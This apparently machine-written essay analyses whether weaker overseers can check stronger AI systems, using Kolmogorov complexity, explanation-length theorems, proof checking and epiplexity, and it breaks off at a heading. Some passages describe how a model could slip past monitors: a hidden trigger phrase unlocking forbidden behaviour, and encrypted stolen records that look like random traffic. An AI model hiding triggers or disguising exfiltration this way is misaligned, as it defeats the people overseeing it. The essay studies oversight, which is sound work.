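# Can a weaker overseer keep track of a stronger AI system?

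## What a weaker overseer would have to know

An overseer judges what an AI system does and decides what to allow. It may be a person, another AI model or an ordinary program. Its job is hard when it is weaker than the system, because it must then rely on something much smaller than the system, such as a summary, a set of test results or an explanation the system has written. Whether such a substitute can be good enough is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one.

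A software project of May 2026 gives the problem a definite size. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code, and its creator had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translate the whole of it from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, gives the figures: eleven days, about 64 copies of Claude at work at the peak, and a change of 1,009,272 added lines for one engineer to accept or refuse. To read each line once in those eleven days, without sleep, he would have had to take in more than sixty lines a minute. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year to write it by hand. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so these are the figures of an interested party.)

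Sumner read a good deal of the new code beside the old, but not all of it. For every copy of Claude that wrote code, at least two others did nothing but look for faults in it, and Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real discrepancies. He merged the change only after Bun's full test suite passed on all six platforms. He has since counted 19 regressions, meaning things that worked before and broke in the translation, and the team has fixed them all.

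A good engineer could have understood most of that job line by line, but there was too much of it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect that the volume of AI output will usually overwhelm human reviewers long before the output is too difficult for experts. Mathematicians faced both problems at once that October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it.

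### Three bounds on the overseer

An overseer can be weaker than an AI system in several ways, and fixing one weakness may not help with another. For example, there may be a limit on the length of the description an overseer can hold. A visitor to a new city has a similar limit if her map only has room for the main roads. The street plan is public and she has a whole flight to study it, but her map still leaves out the alley where her hotel is.

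A limit on computing time is different, because an overseer can have access to all the information it needs and still lack the time to work out the answer. A customs officer at a ferry port may open any crate on a lorry, and a list of the lorry's contents fits on one page, but he has only four minutes because there is a queue. Factoring is a purer example, since the product of two very large prime numbers fits in a few lines and determines both primes, but no ordinary computer could find them in a lifetime using the best published methods.

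An overseer is also limited by the information it gets to see. If the seller of a house won't let a surveyor lift the carpets, the surveyor won't find the rot under the floorboards, even if he stays a week and writes two hundred pages.

Sumner deliberately limited the information his reviewer models had. They saw only the change itself, without the author's reasoning, so that they would not adopt the author's reasons for thinking it correct. Sumner could open any file he liked but had limited time. The mathematicians lacked both time and information. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI disclosed neither the prompts nor the model's name. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that 10 of the 372 families of results came with summaries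 of the model's reasoning.

It matters which limit prevents oversight, because removing one can leave others in place. If a developer gives an overseer all of a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, that removes the limit on information. But the overseer still cannot hold the weights in mind and has no time to work out what they do.

### The shortest description

For the length of a description there is an exact measure, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin reached independently in the 1960s. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define the Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ as the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then halts:

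$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here $U$ is a fixed general-purpose computer, $p$ is a program for it, and $|p|$ is the program's length.

A string of a million ones can be printed by the program "print 1 a million times", which needs about 20 bits for the number and a small fixed amount for the instruction. But a list of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list itself. This is because there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but fewer than $2^{n-k}$ programs shorter than $n-k$ bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in $2^k$ has a program more than $k$ bits shorter than the string. With a million tosses and $k = 20$, fewer than one sequence in a million has a program shorter than 999,980 bits.

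A string can look random even if a short program can produce it. The binary digits of π look like a record of coin tosses, but a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants.

Overseers rarely start from nothing, and the conditional form of the measure allows for that:

$$K(x \mid y) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p, y) = x\,\}$$

$K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given $y$ as input. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) introduces the idea with the trivial case where $y$ is $x$ itself, so the program only has to copy its input. The Bun translation was reviewable partly because it was close to this case. Claude had ported it file by file from 535,496 lines of Zig that the team already knew, following a written guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust ones. Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig understands the Rust, which is close to claiming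 that $K(\text{Rust} \mid \text{Zig}, \text{guide})$ is small, though nobody has worked out how small.

All of this seems to depend on the programming language, and it does, but only up to a constant. For any two general-purpose languages there is a number $C$ such that, for every $x$,

$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C$$

Suppose that the shortest program for $x$ is in Java. A LISP programmer can write a Java compiler in LISP and feed it the Java program. The complexity in LISP therefore exceeds the complexity in Java by at most a constant $C$, the length of the compiler, and the same argument works in the other direction. Because $C$ stays the same however long $x$ is, it becomes negligible for very long objects. Grünwald and Vitányi accept that the theory therefore reveals little about the exact complexity of any single object. The constant matters to an overseer with room for only one page, because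 a compiler is much longer than that. A description that is short in one language may be far too long in the only language the overseer reads.

No program can compute $K$. A search through every program, shortest first, for one that prints $x$ can get stuck, because some programs run forever and no general test identifies them in advance. To see that no other method works, suppose that a program for computing $K$ existed, and that together with a loop running through all strings in order it took up a million bits. Making the loop stop at the first string whose complexity is at least two million bits, and print it, adds about 40 bits to specify the number "two million". A program of about 1,000,040 bits would then print a string that no program under two million bits can print. This contradiction shows that the program for $K$ cannot exist. *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019) lists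 the conditional form of $K$ as uncomputable too.

The remaining test works in only one direction. Anyone who finds a short program for $x$ has shown that $K(x)$ is no larger than that program's length, and file compressors such as gzip give rough upper limits of this kind. Proving that no shorter program exists is harder. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that any fixed sound system of axioms can prove only finitely many random strings to be random. An overseer who is told that a system is too complicated for any short description therefore usually has no way to confirm it.

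An AI system is a rule for turning inputs into outputs, so the measure has to cover functions as well as strings. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) defines $K(f)$ as the length of the shortest program that outputs $f(x)$ for every input $x$. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) stress in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that this length can be much smaller for a neural network than its number of parameters suggests, because networks often compress well. They also use a version of $K$ that admits only programs that finish within set limits of time and memory.

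The plain version doesn't count running time, which is a serious gap for overseers. If a developer has kept the training data, the training code and the random seed, and the process repeats exactly, then the shortest program that produces the finished network from those materials is hardly longer than "run the training again". Running that program could take a data centre months. How much an observer can learn from an object in limited time is a different quantity, with its own theory.

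### Faithful descriptions and adequate ones

A lift inspector who has to decide whether a cable will hold does not need to know the position of every molecule in the steel. She counts broken wires, measures the diameter, and looks up the rated load. She treats cables with the same readings as identical, even though their microscopic structure differs. This is harmless as long as those cables would all hold or all fail. But if one of them has a hidden crack that would make it fail while another would hold, her readings are not enough to decide which cable is safe.

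A description of an AI system is completely faithful if someone could recover from it what the system does on every input. It is adequate if it distinguishes systems that call for different decisions by the overseer, whatever else it omits. Let $D(s)$ be the description of a system $s$ and $a(s)$ the right decision about it. Then $D$ is adequate when, for any two systems $s$ and $t$, $D(s) = D(t)$ implies $a(s) = a(t)$.

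A completely faithful description of $f$ lets one compute all of $f$, so it amounts to a program for $f$ and cannot be shorter than $K(f)$, up to the constant. Rao's impossibility theorems build on this bound. Adequate descriptions have no such minimum length. If the inspector can only pass the lift or close it, one bit is enough, but she needs access to the cable and time to test it to get the right bit. Short adequate descriptions therefore always exist for simple decisions, but that is little help to an overseer who can neither produce one nor check one that somebody else supplies.

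Whether a description is adequate also depends on the decision it informs. After the Rust code had passed its tests, which ran well over a million individual checks on some platforms, Sumner was confident enough to merge it into the main line of development but, by his own account, not yet confident enough to release it.

Whether an explanation is adequate depends on what the overseer has to decide, so its error rate alone can't settle the question. Rao distinguishes an explanation's expected error, its average disagreement with the system on the inputs that turn up in practice, from its worst-case error, the largest disagreement on any input. A limit on the worst-case error also limits the expected error, but not the reverse. Suppose an explanation is wrong about one input in a million, and on that input the system wipes a disk. The expected error is negligible, but the explanation is inadequate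 for anyone deciding whether to give the system access to a disk. Another explanation might get the wording of every answer wrong and still be adequate if the overseer only needs to know whether the system ever touches the disk.

An overseer that kept only the patterns in a system's behaviour and ignored the noise could discard something it needs to know. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a formal way to separate the two. For example, a table of astronomical observations can be reduced to the law of gravity with some parameters, plus measurement errors that have no regularity and so, for most purposes, no meaning. But a secret password that unlocks forbidden behaviour in a model may also be a random string. This method would then class it as noise, even though it may be the most important fact about the model for the overseer.

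One of Sumner's regressions came from a detail nearly that small. A line of the Zig code put a necessary update inside a check, and the Rust version looked almost the same. Zig runs the check in every build of the program, but Rust's release build drops the whole line, including the update. A reviewer who checked only that the two versions looked alike would have found nothing wrong.

Bodkin and colleagues take the strict view that approving AI-written work without comprehending it is meaningless, but their proposal does not demand complete understanding, a standard that would rule out most lifts. They propose that the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent auditors without AI help, and that development of that piece stop if they cannot. These people must thoroughly understand its design and how the implementation behaves, but they need not explain the root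 causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands. In effect, the proposal sets out what an adequate description must contain. It is a sensible way to catch careless engineering, but it is less clearly suited to a model that conceals something, since the concealed part may lie in the internals that people are not required to explain.

### Describing the system or judging its work

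Much of the research on weak overseers is called scalable oversight, which refers to methods meant to let an overseer judge systems whose work it could not judge unaided. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2016 definition by Dario Amodei and others, about making effective use of limited human supervision in training, and a 2022 definition by Samuel Bowman and others, about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The overseer need not be human, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explicitly allows any weak evaluator.

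In weak-to-strong supervision, a weaker model labels examples and a stronger model trains on the labels. Researchers use this as a stand-in for people training systems more capable than themselves. They hope for weak-to-strong generalization, in which the stronger model ends up better at the task than the weaker one.

Some approaches to oversight try to describe the system. Researchers look for a short proof about a network, try to list the features inside it, or read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Other approaches judge the system's work without describing the system. In AI debate, for instance, competing AI systems argue for and against a claim. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the human judge assesses the arguments rather than the underlying task.

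Proof checking is about the clearest case of judging a system's work without being able to describe the system. OpenAI released many of its October manuscripts with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. Checking a proof this way requires no knowledge of the model, so it was possible even though outsiders knew little about it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. For the rest, mathematicians had to read the papers. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error. Even when a formal check succeeds, people still have to judge the assumptions and decide whether the result matters.

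A verdict of this kind applies only to the work that was checked. A proof that passes the check is sound whatever produced it, but the result doesn't show what the same model would do with access to a company's servers. An overseer deciding whether to grant that access needs some description of the model, if only a record of its past behaviour. Otherwise, the overseer has to check each action before the model takes it, and the time available again limits how much can be checked.

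## Theorems on short and fully faithful explanations

An overseer with a completely faithful description of a model could work out the model's answer to any input. Several recent papers try to prove that no such description of a capable model can be short enough for a person to use. Their proofs build on the old observation that there are far more functions than short programs.

### Too few short programs

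A model that reads 20 bits and answers yes or no has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible inputs. Specifying such a model generally takes one bit per input, so there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ different models. There are fewer than $2^{1001}$ programs of at most 1,000 bits, and each computes at most one of these models, so programs of that length can compute fewer than one in $2^{1{,}047{,}575}$ of the models.

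Tolerating mistakes doesn't help much. Suppose an overseer would accept a program that gets 52% of the answers right, when guessing gets about 50%. If a model is picked at random and compared with one fixed program, the chance that they agree on at least 52% of the answers is below $2^{-1210}$. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the chance that a long run of coin tosses strays far from half heads. There are fewer than $2^{1001}$ programs, so the chance that any of them reaches 52% is below $2^{-209}$.

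Rao uses the same method but overstates the result. Rao claims that, for nearly every random function on $n$-bit inputs, any program up to almost $2^n$ bits long is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. The proof only works up to about $0.18 \times 2^n$ bits, which is roughly 189,000 bits in the example. The claim is false for much longer programs. For example, a program that stores the first 786,432 answers, and answers every remaining input with whichever answer is more common among them, is wrong on at most one input in eight.

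Real models are very different from random functions, though. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, count 56 billion bits in the weights of a small language model, with 7 billion parameters of 8 bits each. A table of yes/no answers to every possible input of six ASCII characters would need $2^{42}$ bits, nearly eighty times as many. So on inputs of any useful length, every existing network computes one of the tiny minority of functions with programs much shorter than their tables. A counting argument can't determine how much shorter a network's shortest program might be than its weights.

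A model's weights are a completely faithful description of it, since anyone with the weights and the code can run the model, but they are certainly too long. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night at a normal speed would get through about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, reading the small model's weights would take fourteen years.

### Exact agreement and average agreement

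In Rao's framework an explanation is a simpler function $g$ that stands in for the model $f$. Let $\mathcal{E}(f,g)$ be the error of $g$, either on average or in the worst case. Rao then defines an error function and a complexity function:

$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \min_{K(g)\le k} \mathcal{E}(f,g), \qquad \kappa_f(\delta) = \min\{\,K(g) : \mathcal{E}(f,g)\le\delta\,\}$$

The error function $\varepsilon_f(k)$ is the smallest error that any explanation of at most $k$ bits can achieve. The complexity function $\kappa_f(\delta)$ is the smallest number of bits an explanation needs to have error at most $\delta$. Both describe the same trade-off, because $\varepsilon_f(k)\le\delta$ exactly when $\kappa_f(\delta)\le k$.

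By Rao's complexity gap theorem, any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some input. This is because an explanation that agreed with the model everywhere would be a program for it, and so could not be significantly simpler. But the theorem does not establish how many such inputs there are or whether they matter, and a single wrong answer out of 1,048,576 would satisfy it.

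From this Rao concludes that $\kappa_f(0) = K(f)$, so an explanation with no error must be as complex as the model. This is correct for worst-case error, but Rao also claims it for average error, where it can fail badly. Suppose a model answers "no" to every 20-bit input that begins with 0, and answers inputs that begin with 1 from a fixed table of coin tosses. The table has 524,288 entries, so $K(f)$ is almost certainly about half a million bits. If users only send inputs that begin with 0, the explanation "always no" has an average error of zero, even though it is far shorter than that.

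Rao does consider inputs that never occur, arguing that the simple function plus the corrections needed to recover $f$ would describe $f$ in fewer than $K(f)$ bits. In the example, however, the corrections are the whole table of coin tosses, so the description is no shorter and there is no contradiction. The result holds for average error only if every input has some chance of occurring.

An exact account of a model's behaviour in ordinary use may therefore be far shorter than the model. But an attacker will look for the inputs that the account leaves out.

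### Explanations around a single input

Many models take numbers rather than bits, and their answers change gradually as the numbers change. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as its input. Rao describes such a function in a simple way, by cutting the space of inputs into small cubes and recording one value for each. Suppose every input number lies between 0 and 1, $L$ is 1, and the overseer tolerates an error of 0.1. Then 64 cubes are enough for two input numbers, but for ten this method takes $16^{10}$ cubes, more than a trillion.

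That is the description length one method needs, but some functions have much shorter descriptions. For example, a function that always returns 5 is smooth. (It is also a counterexample to Rao's lower bound, which is supposed to apply to every Lipschitz function.) Still, some smooth functions do need long descriptions. We can cut the ten-dimensional cube into $4^{10}$ smaller ones and build a smooth function by putting either a bump of height 0.125 or a dip of the same depth in each. Any two of these functions differ by 0.25 where one has a bump and the other a dip, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. Since $4^{10}$ is 1,048,576, there are exactly as many of these functions as there were yes/no models on 20 bits, and most of them also need about a million bits.

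Popular explanation tools avoid this problem by explaining one decision at a time. LIME, for instance, fits a simple model to a system's behaviour around a single input. A local explanation can always do at least as well in the worst case as a global one of the same length, because the global one also covers the neighbourhood. Rao also claims that within a radius $r$ of the chosen input, the number of bits needed grows only as fast as $\log(Lr/\delta)$.

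The argument works when the neighbourhood is small enough that a single value suffices for all of it, which in the example means a radius of 0.1. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao's proof divides the neighbourhood into regions and assumes that a short program can return the right value for each, but doesn't explain where the program gets those values. This can't be possible at every radius. If it were, it would be possible for a neighbourhood containing the whole cube, and every function made of bumps and dips would have a short description, but there are more of these functions than short descriptions.

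A bank can therefore give a rejected applicant a short, accurate account of what would have happened if her income had been slightly higher. Her neighbour, with a different income and different debts, may need a different account. An auditor who wants to know how the model treats everyone can't work it out from a few hundred of these accounts.

Rao also concludes that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error. Part of this follows from the complexity gap. If a model is more complex than anything a person can take in, every explanation a person can take in is wrong somewhere. But the error could still be negligible, so Rao assumes that the minimum error eventually passes any threshold as models become more complex. However, the bound used in the proof is the smallest difference between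 two distinct outputs, which doesn't grow with the model. If a credit model reports scores in steps of 0.001, the bound is 0.001 whether the model has a hundred parameters or a trillion. The theorem therefore shows that regulators can't get short explanations of such complex models without any error, but it doesn't rule out explanations with a small error.

### Explaining a model that performs well

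Complexity alone doesn't make a model useful, since a table of coin tosses is as complex as anything of its size. Suzuki and Wang therefore bring in performance. They argue that four conditions cannot all hold at once:

- The environment is complex. On average, the shortest program that turns an input $x$ into the right output $y$ is long, so $K(y\mid x)$ is large.
- The model performs well. Its log loss, $-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)$, is small, where $Q(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to the right output. A probability of one in eight means a log loss of 3 bits.
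- The explanation is completely faithful. A fixed program, the interpreter, can compute the model's probability for any output from the explanation, as precisely as anyone likes.
- People can understand the explanation. This is hard to define, so they use only a minimum requirement, that it be short.

In the last step, ruling out short explanations also rules out understandable ones, because a text too long to read is no use. A short text may still be incomprehensible. This step avoids the long argument over what interpretability means.

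Let $e_x$ be a completely faithful explanation of how the model behaves on the input $x$, $|e_x|$ its length in characters, and $B$ the largest number of bits that one character takes, which is 7 for ASCII text. For every input and output, Suzuki and Wang prove that

$$-\log_2 Q(y\mid x) + B|e_x| + 2\log_2(B|e_x|+1) \;\ge\; K(y\mid x) + c$$

where $c$ is a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the output. Averaging over the inputs and outputs that occur gives the same relation between the averages. An explanation that covers every input must be at least as long as any of the $e_x$, again up to a constant.

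The proof uses the explanation to compress the output. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the output $y$, and Bob already has $x$. She first sends him the explanation, from which he can compute the probability of every possible output. They both then lay the outputs along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. Alice names a point inside $y$'s stretch, which takes about 1,200 binary digits if the stretch has length $2^{-1200}$. Bob can now recover $y$, so her message, together with a fixed decoding program, is a description of $y$ and cannot be shorter than the shortest one. The logarithmic term is the extra length needed to show Bob where the explanation ends and the code begins.

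Suppose the right output has a complexity of 2,000 bits and the model's log loss on it is 1,200 bits. If we ignore the constant, the other 800 bits have to come from the explanation and the logarithmic term. An explanation of 111 ASCII characters takes 777 bits, and the logarithmic term adds about 19, which is just short of 800. So the explanation needs at least 112 characters, or about twenty words of English.

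Anyone can easily read twenty words, and even that figure is too high because it leaves out the constant. In Suzuki and Wang's proof, the constant is negative and includes three times the length of the interpreter, so an interpreter of only 300 bits would cancel all 800 bits. A tighter proof could probably reduce the amount subtracted. But if the explanations are in ordinary English, the interpreter has to turn English into exact probabilities, and the programs that come closest to doing so are language models billions of bits long.

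For a single input, the inequality also never requires an explanation much longer than the answer, and it requires nothing if the model only answers yes or no. This is because a program can always print an output by containing it, so $K(y\mid x)$ can't exceed the length of the output by more than a constant. An output with a complexity of 2,000 bits has to be at least about 286 ASCII characters long, which is more than twice the length of the explanation in the example.

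The same proof gives a stronger result if one treats many questions as a single input. Suppose a model has memorised the phone numbers of a million people, each made of ten random digits. One number has a complexity of about 33 bits, which requires an explanation of about five characters. All million numbers together have a complexity of about 33 million bits, and the model's log loss on them is close to zero. A completely faithful explanation of the model therefore needs about 4.7 million characters, because it has to contain all the numbers in some form. Large language models have memorised many arbitrary facts, so this argument gives a better reason to expect complete descriptions of them to be long than the inequality applied to a single answer.

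A complex environment can still have a short explanation, because only complexity beyond the unavoidable log loss makes an explanation longer. Suppose the right output is a fresh sequence of 2,000 coin tosses. Its complexity is about 2,000 bits, but a perfect model gives every sequence the same probability and has a log loss of exactly 2,000 bits. The log loss accounts for all of the complexity, so "it's a fair coin" is a completely faithful explanation.

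Suzuki and Wang respond to the worry that there may never be any such excess with Proposition 7, which shows that it can be arbitrarily large. Their example is an environment with one input and one correct output, a long string that no short program prints. A model that has memorised the string has no log loss, and a complete explanation of the model must contain the string. But an environment with a single answer is very different from conversation or image generation. They accept that there is little hope of computing the average complexity of a real environment in practice. It remains a hypothesis that this complexity is too high for a short program to do well, and they support it by pointing to how poor text generation was before large language models.

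Another of their results is more encouraging for overseers. They found that measuring the environment by the complexity of its exact rule, meaning the probabilities it gives to every output, doesn't work. Moving a tiny amount of probability from one output of a simple rule to another whose description is enormously long makes the exact rule enormously complex, yet a model that follows the original rule still performs almost as well as the best possible one. So a great deal of complexity may have almost no effect on average performance, and an overseer can often ignore it, unless the output with the long description is the dangerous one.

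Suzuki and Wang list two limits of their theorem. It covers only completely faithful explanations, so it does not apply to one that gets 99% of the probabilities right. It also places no limit on computing time. They advise explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application instead of seeking complete faithfulness.

### Proving that an action is safe

Instead of trying to describe the model, an overseer might ask for a proof that each action complies with a policy. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues that complexity limits this approach too. He adapts a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which applies to any formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list one by one. Every such system has a limit, and it can't prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds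 that limit.

The proof is much like the proof that no program can compute $K$. Suppose that a program of 10,000 bits lists every proof in the system, and that one of these proofs shows that some string has a complexity above a billion bits. With a few hundred extra bits, the program could stop at the first such proof and print the string. But no program of up to a billion bits can print a string that complex. The system therefore has no such proof, even though almost every string of two billion bits is that complex.

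Hasan encodes each action as a string $x$ that contains the system's input, its output and the policy. Let $P(x)$ mean that the output complies with the policy. Hasan's theorem is that, once $n$ is large enough, no fixed formal verifier can prove the statement

$$P(x) \;\text{ and }\; K(x) > n$$

for any $x$. This is correct, since a proof of the whole statement would also prove $K(x) > n$, which Chaitin's theorem rules out. Hasan then draws a corollary: no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant actions whose complexity exceeds a given bound. This does not follow, because a verifier may be able to prove $P(x)$ perfectly well and fail only on $K(x) > n$.

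One of Hasan's own examples shows the problem. A self-driving car has to keep a minimum stopping distance. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs $20^2/(2\times 5) = 40$ metres. The record $x$ may include gigabytes of camera noise, which makes $K(x)$ enormous. But if the record gives the distance to the nearest obstacle as 55 metres, one line of arithmetic proves that the car complied. The verifier can't prove that the camera noise is incompressible, and it has no reason to try. (Whether the obstacle really was 55 metres away is a question about the sensors, which no proof about the record can answer.)

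The same goes for any policy that a program can always check in finite time. Running the check and writing out its steps gives a proof in any formal system that can handle basic arithmetic. Hasan assumes that there are enough compliant actions for some to be very complex. That may well be true, but the complexity doesn't make them harder to certify.

For some policies, no fixed, sound verifier can certify every program that complies. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that this is true of the policy that a program written by an AI system must never delete a file, however long it runs. Even a fairly short program can comply without the verifier being able to certify it. With the figures used above, a little over 10,000 bits would be enough for a program that searches the verifier's proofs for a contradiction and deletes a file if it finds one. If the verifier is sound, this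 program never deletes a file. But to certify the program, the verifier would have to prove its own consistency, and Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot do that.

Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof of compliance to each action for the overseer to check. This doesn't overcome incompleteness. If the verifier's system contains no proof of $P(x)$, there is nothing to attach, and if it does contain one, the verifier could find it unaided given enough time. The remedy does save the overseer time, because the AI system searches for the proof and the overseer only checks it. OpenAI's Lean proofs saved mathematicians work in the same way. The remedy is a good idea because the overseer's computing time is limited, a constraint that Hasan's theorem explicitly leaves out.

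### Descriptions for one decision

The phone directory example shows why a completely faithful description of any model that knows a lot is probably long. But none of the three papers rules out a short description made for a particular decision. Suppose a developer passes everything a model produces through a fifty-line filter that removes one forbidden command. The whole system is about as complex as the model, but an overseer who only wants to know whether the command can get out needs just a proof about the filter, and the length of that proof doesn't depend on the model's size.

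At the other extreme, a phone company may have to guarantee that its model gives every number correctly. Whether it can do so depends on all million answers, so a self-contained description has to determine them all. But if the company still has the official directory, the description can be "the same as the directory", and a program can check it number by number.

Most decisions about AI systems fall in between, and the papers give no way to calculate how long an adequate description must be. Rao comes closest by defining explanation requirements for a specific purpose. A regulator would specify the inputs that matter, the error it can tolerate on them and the kinds of explanation it will accept. For example, a bank supervisor could ask for a decision tree that matches a lending model on 99% of real applications. Rao suggests that the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act may conflict with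 its demand for accuracy. But the Act, as Rao quotes it, requires "sufficient transparency", which seems much closer to a standard for a purpose than a demand for complete faithfulness.

Such a requirement works well when the regulator knows which inputs matter. The bank supervisor, for example, can use last year's applications. But an overseer who suspects that a secret phrase changes a model's behavior can't include the phrase in the list of inputs, because she doesn't know it. Suzuki and Wang's advice to explain the important parts has the same problem, since someone has to find those parts first.

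## What an observer with limited computing time can see

The theorems on short explanations limit only the length of a description. Even a very short description can be useless to an overseer who lacks the time to find it or work out what follows from it.

With unlimited time, a program of a page or two could play perfect chess by following every possible continuation to the end of the game and picking the move with the best guaranteed result. But Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about $10^{120}$ continuations, so no computer could finish choosing the first move. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, can choose a move in seconds, but it needs a network with millions of parameters. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast to argue that a theory of information has to take the observer's computing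 time into account.

### A million bits from a 128-bit seed

Other short descriptions are easy to run but would take far too long to find. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Suppose Alice tosses a coin 128 times to get a seed and stretches it to a million bits. If the generator's code takes 10,000 bits, the Kolmogorov complexity of the result is at most about 10,128 bits, roughly 1% of its length. Anyone with the generator and the seed can reproduce the string almost instantly. Without the seed, Bob could try every possible one, but there are $2^{128}$ of them, and a machine that tried a billion billion per second would take about eleven trillion years.

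Cryptographers call a generator secure if no fast test can tell its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. "Fast" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator is secure in this sense exactly when no fast method can predict its next bit noticeably better than chance. So if the generator is secure, a fast method would let Bob do little better than toss a coin for the last bit, even after he had seen the first 999,999.

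Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. They exist if one-way functions do, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, but nobody has proved that those exist either. The definition of security also concerns what happens as seeds get longer, so it guarantees nothing about a 128-bit seed in particular. People trust real generators because cryptographers have tried hard to break them and failed.

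Encryption programs often hide a message by combining it with the output of a pseudorandom generator. If an overseer finds a million random-looking bits in an AI system's outgoing traffic, they could be stolen customer records that have been encrypted, or random test data. Learning that the bits have a short description doesn't help her unless she also learns the generator's seed.

### Dividing data into structure and noise

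Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", for how much structure an observer with limited computing time can extract from data. They consider every program $P$ that can, within a time limit $T$, generate sample datasets and give the probability of any dataset. One can then describe a dataset $X$ in two parts, by writing down the program and then encoding the data with the program's probabilities. The second part takes about $\log_2 1/P(X)$ bits, as it did when Alice sent Bob an output. The best program $P^*$ makes the expected total as short as possible:

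$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs that meet the time limit. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, and the expected length of the encoded data is the time-bounded entropy:

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$$

Suppose the data are a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A 50-bit program that treats the coin as fair encodes the tosses in a million bits. A 100-bit program that includes the bias encodes them in about 469,000. If no other program gives a smaller total, $S_T$ is 100 bits and $H_T$ is about 469,000. A longer program is worthwhile only if it shortens the encoded tosses by more than the length it adds.

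A fair coin again needs only a very short description, while the tosses themselves still take a million bits, so random strings have almost no epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure generator looks nearly the same to a fast observer. For an output of $n$ bits,

$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon < H_T \le n + c, \qquad S_T \le c + n\varepsilon$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the largest advantage that any fast test has over guessing. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, $n\varepsilon$ is only 0.001 bits for a million-bit output. Nearly all of the million bits therefore count as noise, even though they came from 128 coin tosses.

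This result assumes that a new seed is drawn each time, so the best program can't contain it. If $X$ is always the one string that Alice generated, the best program can include her seed, and it would then be at most about 10,128 bits long and leave no noise. Bob would still need trillions of years to find that program, but the definition only limits how long the program runs. Epiplexity therefore measures what an observer could do if somebody gave her the best program.

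It also doesn't measure importance. An encrypted copy of the customer records would count as almost pure noise, just as the secret password did under the method Grünwald and Vitányi describe.

### When less time requires a longer description

Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to show that an observer with less computing time does not always find less structure. These automata are rows of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify one.

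In the first experiment, language models were trained to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the models learned quickly, so the data had little epiplexity or entropy. Under rule 30 they made no progress, and nearly everything in the data counted as noise. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly, so the data had high epiplexity. The three rules are equally short, but they differ greatly in what a limited observer can learn from their results.

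Finzi and colleagues then compared two ways of predicting rule 54. One model predicted the final row directly, while another worked through the intermediate rows. When computing time was scarce, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity grew with more training time. They think this model was learning how patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain amount of computing time, the step-by-step model suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because that model had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly.

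An overseer who lacks the computing time to run a system may likewise need a description of its behaviour that is longer than the system's own code. Finzi and colleagues expect the sudden drop to be unusual, though, and think that with natural data, more computing time will usually reveal more structure.

### Estimating epiplexity from training

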